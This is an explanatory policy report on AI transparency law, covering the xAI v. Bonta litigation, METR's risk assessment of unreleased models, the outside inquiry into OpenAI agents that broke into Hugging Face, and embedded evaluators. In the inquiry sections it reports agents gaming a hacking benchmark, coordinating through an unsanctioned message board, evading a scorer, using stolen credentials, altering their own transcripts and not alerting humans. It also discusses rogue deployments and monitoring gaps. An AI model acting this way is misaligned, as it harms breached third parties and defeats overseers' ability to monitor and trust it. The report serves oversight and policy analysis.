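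The closest precedent in xAI's favour is *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a 2024 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. A state law required large social media companies to report whether and how their policies defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. A company can hardly explain what it counts as extremism without taking a political position. The court held that these reports were not commercial speech, applied strict scrutiny, and concluded that this part of the law would probably fail.

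xAI says that AB 2013 has the same flaw. A legislative analysis described the disclosures as a way to help "identify and mitigate biases", and xAI infers that California wants to influence what its models say by exposing the data behind them. Bernal found nothing in the statute to support this. He noted that another passage about biased data, which xAI had quoted against the state, came from a labour federation that supported the bill. A buyer might simply want to know whether a model had trained on medical data. On this point Bernal has the better argument, because a company can state where it got its data without taking sides on anything.

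Bernal therefore treated the summaries as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. He was tempted to use the *Zauderer* test but noted that the Supreme Court has rarely applied it outside misleading advertising. California's win is weaker than it may appear, because Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win its free-speech claim, for instance by producing evidence that such summaries are of little use to consumers.

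### How much detail the state can demand

A law is unconstitutionally vague if an ordinary person can't tell what it requires, or if it leaves officials free to enforce it as they please. xAI complains that AB 2013 does not define "dataset" and that the high-level summary it requires could mean 100 words or 100 pages. Bernal thought the 12 topics gave enough guidance, and observed that xAI had no trouble using the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint. The statute mentions both training and development, and he put off deciding whether it covers only training data or everything used in development.

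The practical dispute is over how much detail the law requires companies to disclose. xAI has already published a summary that it says reveals no trade secrets. If California accepts that summary, the company has lost very little. But the state would not rule out enforcement, and PPC Land explains that this refusal helped give xAI the right to sue.

If the summaries California requires are vague enough to protect every secret, they may tell consumers almost nothing, which would make it harder for the state to show that the law advances a substantial interest. More detailed summaries would be more useful but easier to attack as a taking. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) describes a brief arguing that undisclosed data can hide illegal material or *benchmark contamination*, which occurs when a model has trained on the questions later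 used to test it. Both are good reasons to want disclosure, but a summary that lists "public internet data" would reveal neither problem.

### The appeal and the Oregon drug-price case

The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not ruled by 28 November. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to Popular AI. The court is deciding only whether to block enforcement temporarily, and Bernal has paused the rest of the case until it rules. Developers must keep publishing their summaries in the meantime.

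xAI argues on appeal that the only interest California offered in the lower court was "consumer curiosity", as MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) reports. California says the summaries help people to compare systems and to work out where a model's biases or limitations might come from. It wants a more lenient test than Bernal used. So does a prominent free-speech organisation, whose case page, the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues for relaxed review of laws that give the public accurate information about products.

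The precedent most helpful to California is the Ninth Circuit's *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), which upheld an Oregon law requiring drug companies to report and explain certain price increases. The court classed the reports as commercial speech. *What you don't know can hurt you*, from Part of the Appeal, explains that the court did not decide whether the *Zauderer* test applied because the law passed intermediate scrutiny. The drug companies' takings claim also failed. Oregon publishes trade secrets only if the public interest requires it, and the property-law blog inversecondemnation notes that the state had not published any.

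That precedent may not last. PhRMA (2026), the drug industry's trade association, has asked the Supreme Court to review both parts of the ruling, and xAI (2026) filed a brief in support. In June the Court asked the federal government for its views, which Morgan (2026), whose organisation opposes the Oregon law, reads as a sign of interest. The petition also shows a weakness in applying the ruling to AI. PhRMA asks whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can ever reasonably expect to keep their trade secrets. AI developers faced little regulation until recently, so they have a stronger claim to that expectation than drug companies do.

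If the Ninth Circuit applies strict scrutiny in a broad ruling, companies could use that ruling to challenge the transparency duties in SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois. A ruling for xAI on trade secrets or vagueness would probably do less damage to other transparency laws. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose group filed a brief supporting California, expects the state to win. But he warns in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* that repeated requests for injunctions could keep suspending and reviving such laws unpredictably.

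### Three ways to require disclosure

A state that wants to know more about a developer's new model could require the company to publish a data summary, as AB 2013 does. The free-speech claim against such a duty is fairly weak, since the company would be stating facts about its own product. The risk of a taking of trade secrets grows with the detail required. The description "licensed medical records" reveals little, but a list of every supplier and the quantity bought from each would help a rival. The state could lower this risk by covering only models trained after the law passes and by letting companies withhold genuine trade secrets.

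The state could instead require a published risk assessment, for example of whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon. Letting the company redact trade secrets, as SB 53 does, would reduce that problem but would not answer an objection to compelled speech. Unlike a test score, a judgement that a risk is acceptable is an opinion on a disputed question, and a company would compare a duty to publish one to the duty in *X Corp.* The state would be safer asking the company to describe, in its own words, the tests it ran and the conclusions it reached than dictating categories and demanding a judgement on each. The state's interest would also be stronger, because preventing mass deaths matters more than informing shoppers.

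A confidential filing to a regulator is legally the safest of these options, especially if it consists of existing records such as test results and incident logs. Competitors learn nothing from it, so the trade secrets keep their value, and the company doesn't have to tell the public anything. But confidentiality doesn't remove every objection. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that California probably could not require online businesses to report on how their services might expose children to harmful material, even though the state would have kept the reports confidential. The businesses would have had to form opinions about harmful content and give them to the government. A regulator who asks for existing logs avoids most of this problem.

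That legal safety would leave the public with much less information. A hospital choosing between two models could not compare their risks, and independent researchers could not catch an error that the regulator had missed. Voters would have trouble telling whether anyone had read the filing, whereas under AB 2013 they can at least see how little a company has disclosed.

Promising confidentiality can also make it harder for a government to warn people later. Under *Monsanto*, a government that promises to protect trade secrets and then publishes them may have to compensate their owner, even if it had good reason to publish. A legislature can reduce this risk by stating in advance when the regulator may release a filing or the results of an audit. Oregon did so with its public-interest exception, which the Supreme Court may review.

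## METR's assessment of four companies' unreleased models

Under both SB 53 and AB 2013, a developer can put off most public disclosure by not releasing its model. In February and March 2026, four of the largest developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) let METR study models that they were using internally, although no law required it. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the public account of what it found.

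### Why rules tied to release miss internal use

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing just before release is inadequate for AI. That approach makes sense for cars and children's toys, where the main danger is to the buyer. But even before release, an AI model used inside the company that built it may have access to the company's code and to the computers that train its successors. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) warns that a sabotaged or badly behaved model inside the company could take over computing resources, copy itself to outside servers, or plant faults in later models.

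Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, predicted in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that AI companies would first use their most advanced systems internally. By that summer, an OpenAI model had performed at gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition, and the company did not plan to release it for months. As AI Frontiers explains, companies have good reasons to hold a model back, including safety testing, but they also have a commercial motive. If a model speeds up a company's own research, selling access to it gives competitors the same help. This motive gets stronger as models improve, so the most capable models may increasingly be ones that outsiders have never heard of.

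In 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), Rob Wiblin says that transparency laws in California, New York and the European Union cover models only once companies start selling them. He overlooks the confidential summaries on internal use under California's SB 53, but he is right about what the public there can read. A federal review before release can also miss a model that its developer never discloses. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an advocacy group's commentary on METR's findings, objects that virtually every AI bill in Congress concentrates on testing before release.

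Testing only the model, even if done earlier, would not close the gap. Wiblin points out that what a model can get away with inside a company depends partly on the company's security, which a test of the model does not measure. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a 2026 conference paper, covers the use, safeguards and governance of internal models as well as their capabilities.

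### How the pilot worked

METR had evaluated individual models for years, often around the time of their release. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it also asked the company an "assurance checklist" of questions. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for that summer, the answers made it more confident that its test results were not misleading. By November, METR planned to assess each company as a whole at regular intervals and combine the results into a public report on the industry, according to its *Progress Report* (2025) for the autumn.

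For the pilot, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the technology was progressing.

Much of this information came through a questionnaire. Ajeya Cotra, who led the work on the report, describes the questionnaire's limits in *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026). METR had to decide in advance what argument it wanted to make about risk, then write questions whose connection to *misalignment* (AI systems acting against their developers' intentions) was obvious at a glance. It could ask whether a model's design let it think in a form that people can't read. All four companies said no, and METR had some evidence of its own from measuring how well models performed without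 written reasoning. But it could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers before METR received them. An evaluator working this way can investigate dangers it already suspects but is unlikely to discover new ones.

METR then wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which non-public facts about itself METR could publish. METR wrote the public report last. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication, as a courtesy, and made minor edits in response, but they had no right to approve the report.

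Confidentiality also affected the analysis. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) says that only researchers directly involved may discuss the most sensitive facts about unreleased models, and that they use codenames. Cotra says that for months only a tiny group within METR could see everything that went into the report. Once the companies had finished their redactions, the group could talk to more of its peers, who raised considerations it had missed, but by then METR had already chosen its questions and collected the answers.

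### What METR concluded

METR assessed whether AI agents inside the four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a *rogue deployment*, which it defines as a set of AI agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

As evidence of the agents' means, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own systems to working out how to imitate sunlight. The agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. They did much worse on tasks that required stealth, strategic judgement or an understanding of an opponent.

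The evidence on motive is harder to interpret. When agents faced hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions in order to finish the work or appear to have finished it. On one programming task, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts once the task was hard enough, according to a passage from the report that 80,000 Hours quotes. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme action to gain long-term power. Wiblin suggests that a rogue deployment could have a more mundane motive, because an agent short of computing power might take some to complete its assignment.

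METR's evidence on opportunity was its most uneven across the four companies. It found that the companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. One METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing one of these systems, under a separate arrangement that an Anthropic employee had initiated. METR had no comparable exercise at Google, Meta or OpenAI, so it relied more on what those companies told it.

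METR judged that internal agents plausibly could have started a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. 80,000 Hours' introduction to its video states the finding less cautiously, omitting the word "plausibly" and describing models pursuing "their own independent goals".

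The reassuring part of METR's conclusion assumes that somebody at the company is actively investigating. Two months after the report came out, OpenAI did not know about the break-in by its agents until Hugging Face told it. The break-in began in a test, so it is an imperfect check on METR's forecast about agents in everyday internal use. Still, it is a reason to take little comfort from what an active investigation would find.

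### Silent exits and missing evidence

METR acknowledges that the pilot had weaknesses and "was not designed to provide robust accountability". The most serious weakness is that any company could leave for any reason, without the public hearing of it, until it approved the non-public information about itself. The private reports came before that approval, so a company could read METR's assessment of it and then decide whether to stay.

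If METR had privately told one company that its safeguards were far worse than the others', that company would have had the strongest reason to leave. The public report would then have described only the three better companies, and readers would not have known that a fourth had taken part. The option to leave also gave companies leverage while they stayed, because METR had to keep all four willing to continue.

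The four named companies stayed in the exercise even though its conclusion was unflattering, but outsiders cannot rule out that a fifth company joined and then quietly left. METR lists Amazon alongside these four as a past partner in piloting risk assessments, and outsiders cannot tell whether that refers to this exercise or, as may well be the case, a separate one.

Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR marked a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it concedes was subjective. Companies removed several details that supported METR's main claims, and the report does not mark where they were. METR's claims may therefore have better support than readers can see, but a reader who finds the evidence for a claim thin can't tell whether a company removed the rest or METR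 never had it.

METR also left out some unflattering claims that it says were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment. A careful evaluator might cut such claims anyway, but the omission is more worrying because METR mentions it while explaining how its need for good relationships with companies affected its decisions. In the same passage, METR says it seldom contested redactions without a strong reason and tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety.

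The public probably lost more from METR's decision not to compare companies than from the missing claims. Readers learned that small rogue deployments were plausible at leading AI companies, but the report gave them little help in working out which company was least able to stop them. Unlike the Transparency Index, the report also put no pressure on companies to avoid a conspicuously low rank.

### How much of an improvement it was

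METR stands by its conclusions. It argues that the pilot involved more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than earlier outside evaluations had. In some of those earlier evaluations, METR had to submit its reports to the company for approval.

A later review used the older terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of a report that Anthropic had written about its own risks in August 2026. The reviewers had only that internal report to work from, and Anthropic could redact their review or veto its publication. It did neither, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. But reviewers who know that a company holds a veto may soften their findings to avoid it. In the pilot, by contrast, METR ran its own tests and no company could block the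 public report.

The companies could not veto METR's conclusions, which made the assessment more independent. But that independence was limited, because a company could remove any non-public fact that METR wanted to cite as support and, for most of the process, could withdraw altogether. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, published four months after the report, that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that outsiders can recognise the ones who are too friendly to companies. The pilot only partly met this standard because the companies controlled so much of the evidence.

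Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not independent enough to be one. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that accountants with close personal ties to a client would have to step aside from an audit, and adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges was writing about a later plan to place METR staff inside Anthropic, but the objections also apply to the pilot.

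METR's finances and record weaken the charge that it simply serves the companies. It is funded by donations, takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept gifts from employees of frontier developers, though it uses large amounts of free model access. It has also publicly criticised Anthropic, one of its partners. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research.

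Gyges's point about authority is much harder to answer, and METR has largely conceded it. In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. After the pilot, METR could not make a company fix a fault, delay a model or even answer another question.

The public still learned more from the pilot than it has so far from SB 53's compulsory but confidential summaries on internal use. METR needed the companies' permission, but it could test the models itself and publish a conclusion about them. A law could require companies to allow this kind of evaluation and bar them from withdrawing. Cotra would ideally go further and let outsiders see everything a company's own researchers can see. She accepts that this would almost entirely wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property, and expects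 a more limited system built on outside audits.

### Whether the repeat has begun

METR tentatively planned to run a similar process in late 2026 with any willing companies. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise, covering August to October 2026, after the one for February and March. But no second report on the four companies had appeared by early December. METR's *Updates* include none up to 5 November, and its home page instead featured an assessment of how far AI was accelerating research at Anthropic in October. The second exercise may be that assessment, or a wider one whose results are still to come. If METR has kept the silent-exit option, the public may not learn whether a company from the first round has dropped out.

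METR has gained deeper access to two of the four companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was starting to get employee-like access. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) describes more limited agreements that OpenAI signed in November with METR and three other assessors. These arrangements do not extend to Google or Meta, so METR would need to repeat the pilot or sign new agreements to examine those companies' unreleased models.

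## The outside inquiry into the OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face

After the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI agreed to let outsiders study what some of its agents had actually done, whereas METR's pilot examined what AI agents inside a company might do. SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI even to report the break-in, so the company could decide how much about it to disclose to anyone else.

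Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety research group Redwood Research, carried out the inquiry. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they describe what the agents did and are unusually open about the limits of their work.

### What the agents did

The break-in grew out of ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests how well AI agents can hack software. Each agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a secret string called a flag. From 7 July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. Many of the tasks were broken because an estimated 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be hacked through the intended flaw.

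OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they all used the same internal store of software packages. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages there and asked for help. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had joined this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, many about ways to cheat. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face and reached some of its private databases and code. Hugging Face locked the last of them out on 13 July.

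Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They did not simply submit it, because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that an automatic scorer would fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. Much of their effort went into getting past this check, which, as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI was not running.

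Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Early coverage, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, had described the attack as an attempt to steal the benchmark's solutions. In their written reasoning, agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One refused to join. Only three to six appear to have considered alerting a human, and none did.

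### The terms

OpenAI and the investigators reached their agreement on 29 July. They planned two days on OpenAI's premises, which became six days over three visits, the last ending on 16 August. OpenAI set the dates under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were any of them in internal use?
2. What instructions did the agents receive?
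3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the benchmark contribute to their behaviour?

The first six questions resemble ones that METR had already published as a guide to investigating such incidents. OpenAI asked for the seventh. The answer was yes, because an agent given an impossible task has a strong reason to look for a way around it. The question was sensible, but it draws attention to the benchmark, and no question on the list draws as much attention to OpenAI's training or security.

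The investigators took no payment. They did use roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, which they needed to analyse the evidence.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the public report, except a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. That exception was an improvement on METR's pilot, from which a company could have withdrawn without anyone knowing. OpenAI had also announced that it would work with METR, so dropping the inquiry quietly would have been difficult.

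OpenAI used its right to redact. The investigators' private report included more than 100 passages of raw chain of thought, and the company allowed 30 in the public version, so some of the others are only paraphrased there. OpenAI also removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions.

### What they could not examine

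About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls the "highly-persistent internal model". The investigators could not query the model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either.

Restricting access to a model that has just attacked another company is a defensible precaution, but it made explanations of the attack much harder to test. One way to test whether the impossible tasks caused the attack would be to give the same model solvable tasks and see whether it still cheated. The investigators could not do this and could only read what the model had done on one occasion.

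The Decoder summarised what METR had said, before this inquiry began, that a thorough investigation would need. The comparison is not flattering to OpenAI.

| What METR wanted | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from 7 July onwards |
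| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |

METR had accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. This inquiry was the narrower kind. It did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced such agents. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the company's plans for preventing another breach.

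The inquiry's date window excluded two other sets of events, so the investigators did not examine them. According to OpenAI's presentation at Black Hat, a security conference, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. Agents also continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

Even within the period the inquiry covered, the investigators could not judge what may be OpenAI's most questionable decision, the approval of a restart on 7 July. On 4 July, agents' heavy use of the package store had caused an outage. OpenAI paused some evaluations while it dealt with a flaw that had given agents administrator access, and it replaced the store on 6 July. A day after the restart was approved, agents were leaving one another messages again. Investigating the company's conduct would have meant finding out who approved the restart and what they knew about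 the earlier message boards, but this inquiry reported only the sequence of events.

Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, objects to describing the incident as agents "going rogue" because the phrase obscures OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made the breach possible. The agreed questions have a similar effect because nearly all of them are about the agents.

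### Evidence that the agents could alter

The investigators worked mainly from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and raw chain of thought. On the first visit, OpenAI supplied only about 80 selected transcripts and then about 200 more. The investigators proposed a broader set, but OpenAI chose to proceed without it, saying it would take substantial time to assemble.

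During their second visit, the investigators traced a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them and found that the transcripts they had covered only a minority of the activity. OpenAI repeated the analysis and put the share at about 30%. It then invited the investigators back and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple text search for agents that had used the board. This time the investigators could link 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in their set. Allowing for gaps in individual transcripts, they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the board's activity between 7 and 13 July.

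Other investigators could copy this check. They would need only a second record to compare with the company's evidence, and wouldn't have to trust the company's word that the evidence is complete. The check mattered here because the investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had altered parts of their own transcripts. If they had stopped after the planned two days, the public report would have missed one of its main findings.

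In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, parts of the record did not match what the agent had done. All the cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. The agents' reasoning suggests that they were trying to fool the automatic scorer and had little interest in human readers. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the search missed some cases the investigators knew about from other sources, and a successful alteration might leave nothing to find.

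The message board has a similar weakness, because agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it by the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents changed the board much, but they could not rule it out. Because the agents under investigation had been able to write to some of the logs, those logs are a less neutral check on witnesses' accounts than investigators usually have.

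The second problem was volume. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and three people could not read them in six days. They gave most of the work to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Wijk and colleagues tried to spot-check this analysis but say that in practice they had to defer to it substantially.

The AI analysts made ordinary mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. When one agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent-looking description, the AI analyst's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but were not confident they would have noticed.

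One of the investigators wrote in a post on X, archived by The Code, that the team had no strong reason to expect deliberate sabotage from its AI analysts, and that understanding such incidents will probably get harder. Using a model from another developer would have avoided the most obvious conflict. OpenAI might not have wanted its raw transcripts on a competitor's servers, but running an open-weight model on OpenAI's own machines would have avoided that problem. The report doesn't say whether the investigators were free to use either.

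These problems affect some findings more than others. The numbers of agents and messages are fairly reliable, because the board and the transcripts can be checked against each other. The account of motives is less reliable, because it depends partly on an AI's classification of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour. The AI labeled the main motive as learning about the scorer for around 60% of them, and as finding solutions or other agents' transcripts for around 30%. The investigators had no time to inspect those labels carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to separate. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans needs the most caution, since an AI analyst that reads transcripts charitably is liable to overlook deception.

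### Was it independent?

Some readers thought the terms ruled out independence altogether. In the comments on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, because OpenAI could remove material it disliked and METR and Redwood depended on its goodwill for access to any future incident. The commenter praised the investigators' work and blamed OpenAI for the restrictions. Another thought the investigators should have refused to continue once it became clear that agents had begun coordinating before the period for which the investigators had good records.

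METR answered the main charge in a footnote to the report. It says its need for good relationships with companies influenced its judgement calls, as it had in the pilot, and so did a worry that this inquiry might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. METR still stands by its substantive conclusions.

This answer is honest, but it is also a significant admission, because readers cannot tell which passages would have been blunter if METR had not needed to be invited back. OpenAI also gave feedback beyond redactions, and the investigators changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response.

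The public would probably have been worse off if the investigators had refused to continue. Only OpenAI would have described the transcripts, and complaining about missing data would not have gotten the investigators more. The report contains plenty that embarrasses the company, and OpenAI did not stop its publication. The investigators seem to have had real freedom in how they answered the seven questions, but they had much less say over which questions to ask. The public still has to rely on OpenAI for information on the subjects left out.

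OpenAI published its own account on the same day. The two investigations were less independent than Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) suggested by calling them parallel, because the outside inquiry informed OpenAI's analysis and both teams drew on OpenAI's records. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company engaged outside advisers, including the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

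The agreement did not require OpenAI to act on the investigators' findings. The company says it has since improved its monitoring, with more scrutiny of agents' chains of thought and the tools they use, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators' terms did not allow them to assess those changes.

### How air-accident investigators get evidence

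The LessWrong commenter who denied that the inquiry was independent wanted a neutral body with access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates air accidents. The commenter thought legislators should consider requiring such access after sufficiently serious incidents if companies would not grant it voluntarily.

The NTSB can investigate without an airline's permission. Under the federal statute published by GovInfo, it can hold hearings, put witnesses under oath, and subpoena testimony and evidence. If a company refuses to comply, the NTSB can ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena. Its staff can also enter an accident site and inspect related records and equipment. An AI investigator with these powers could have demanded OpenAI's logs from May onwards, questioned the people who approved the restart, and sought supervised access to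 the model that OpenAI had locked away.

The Board also decides what it publishes. It can disclose a trade secret to the public when health and safety require it, usually after giving the owner a chance to comment. It relies on manufacturers and airlines for technical help, much as METR relied on OpenAI's researchers, but those companies do not write its conclusions. Even other government agencies that join an investigation may not take part in deciding the probable cause, according to the law as posted on CustomsMobile.

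Compulsory powers would remove much of the worry behind METR's footnote, since a company could no longer punish an investigator by refusing the next inquiry. Federal law also bars the use of the Board's reports in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies one less reason to fight its conclusions. The NTSB's governing law, reproduced in FedLexGraph's *Chapter 11*, bars public members of a special board of inquiry from having a financial interest in an aviation business involved in the accident. A similar rule for AI inquiries would not cover friendships with a company's staff, which METR's critics might want it to cover.

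The air-crash investigation model would need changes to suit AI. An aircraft crash is obvious, but an AI company may miss what its own agents have done, as OpenAI did. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the public has learned of recent incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the businesses that agents breached. A board with strong powers would be of little use if nobody had to report incidents to it. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI therefore wants both mandatory reporting and the power to investigate serious cases.

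Speed would be another difficulty. Daily Journal's *The role of the NTSB in aircraft accident litigation* explains that the NTSB can take two years or more to reach its conclusions. By then, an AI company may have replaced the models involved several times. The outside inquiry at OpenAI reported six weeks after Hugging Face shut the agents out. An AI board could publish early findings and keep investigating, as the NTSB does with its preliminary reports. It would still need a large computing budget, judging by what three people spent on six days' work.

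Criminal investigations could also interfere with an outside inquiry. The NTSB's inquiries normally take priority over those of other federal agencies, which PolicyRisk describes as a way to protect evidence. But the FBI takes priority if the attorney general determines that an intentional crime may have caused the accident. A break-in by AI agents looks like a crime to the victim, and Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. A law on AI incidents would have to specify which investigation takes priority when the apparent hacker turns out to be a model.

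The NTSB can only recommend changes. A separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, decides whether to make most of them compulsory for airlines. This separation lets investigators criticise the regulator, but it works only if a regulator exists to receive the recommendations. The United States has no equivalent regulator for frontier AI.

Congress could act without creating a new body. *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026), published by the Brennan Center for Justice, proposes that Congress examine the systemic failures behind such incidents with a view to regulation. Its committees already have subpoena power, but they would need to borrow people who can interpret agent transcripts. A subpoena also does not guarantee quick answers, as California found before it sued OpenAI. On 30 September, the day after Toh's proposal appeared, METR's president,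 Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony on the break-in and similar incidents across the industry, according to METR.

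## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days at OpenAI and could not run the main model involved. An *embedded evaluator* works inside a company for longer, with access close to an employee's, and might notice problems while a model is still in training. In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for such evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI have since let the first ones in, on very different terms.

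### The September pledges

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the first pledge in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to slow down. In a passage that Gyges quotes, he proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check that the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Anthropic immediately committed to the proposal, without waiting for its competitors.

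Amodei called this access the key step in verifying any commitment to slow down. If several companies promised to train their models more slowly, each would want proof that the others were complying, and most of it would be inside those companies' offices. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes station inside banks.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, followed on 12 September with a promise that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An open letter published six days later also cites posts by Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

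Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. If that description is accurate, the Accord requires much less than Amodei and Altman promised, since a company could partner with an evaluator and still give it very little access. OpenAI presented its later arrangements as meeting its commitments under the Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz reads this as a retreat from the stronger promise, though he hopes the first agreements will lead to it.

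### What the two companies agreed to

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. It said it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this material on the public's behalf and share evidence and reasoned conclusions. The arrangement is therefore partly a substitute for disclosure, and its value to the public depends on how much evidence the evaluators can pass on.

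Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware and a place to work. They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). 春夏冬 also reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis. The company can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face.

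OpenAI's programme is broader but shallower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and the interpretability company Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the most detailed terms.

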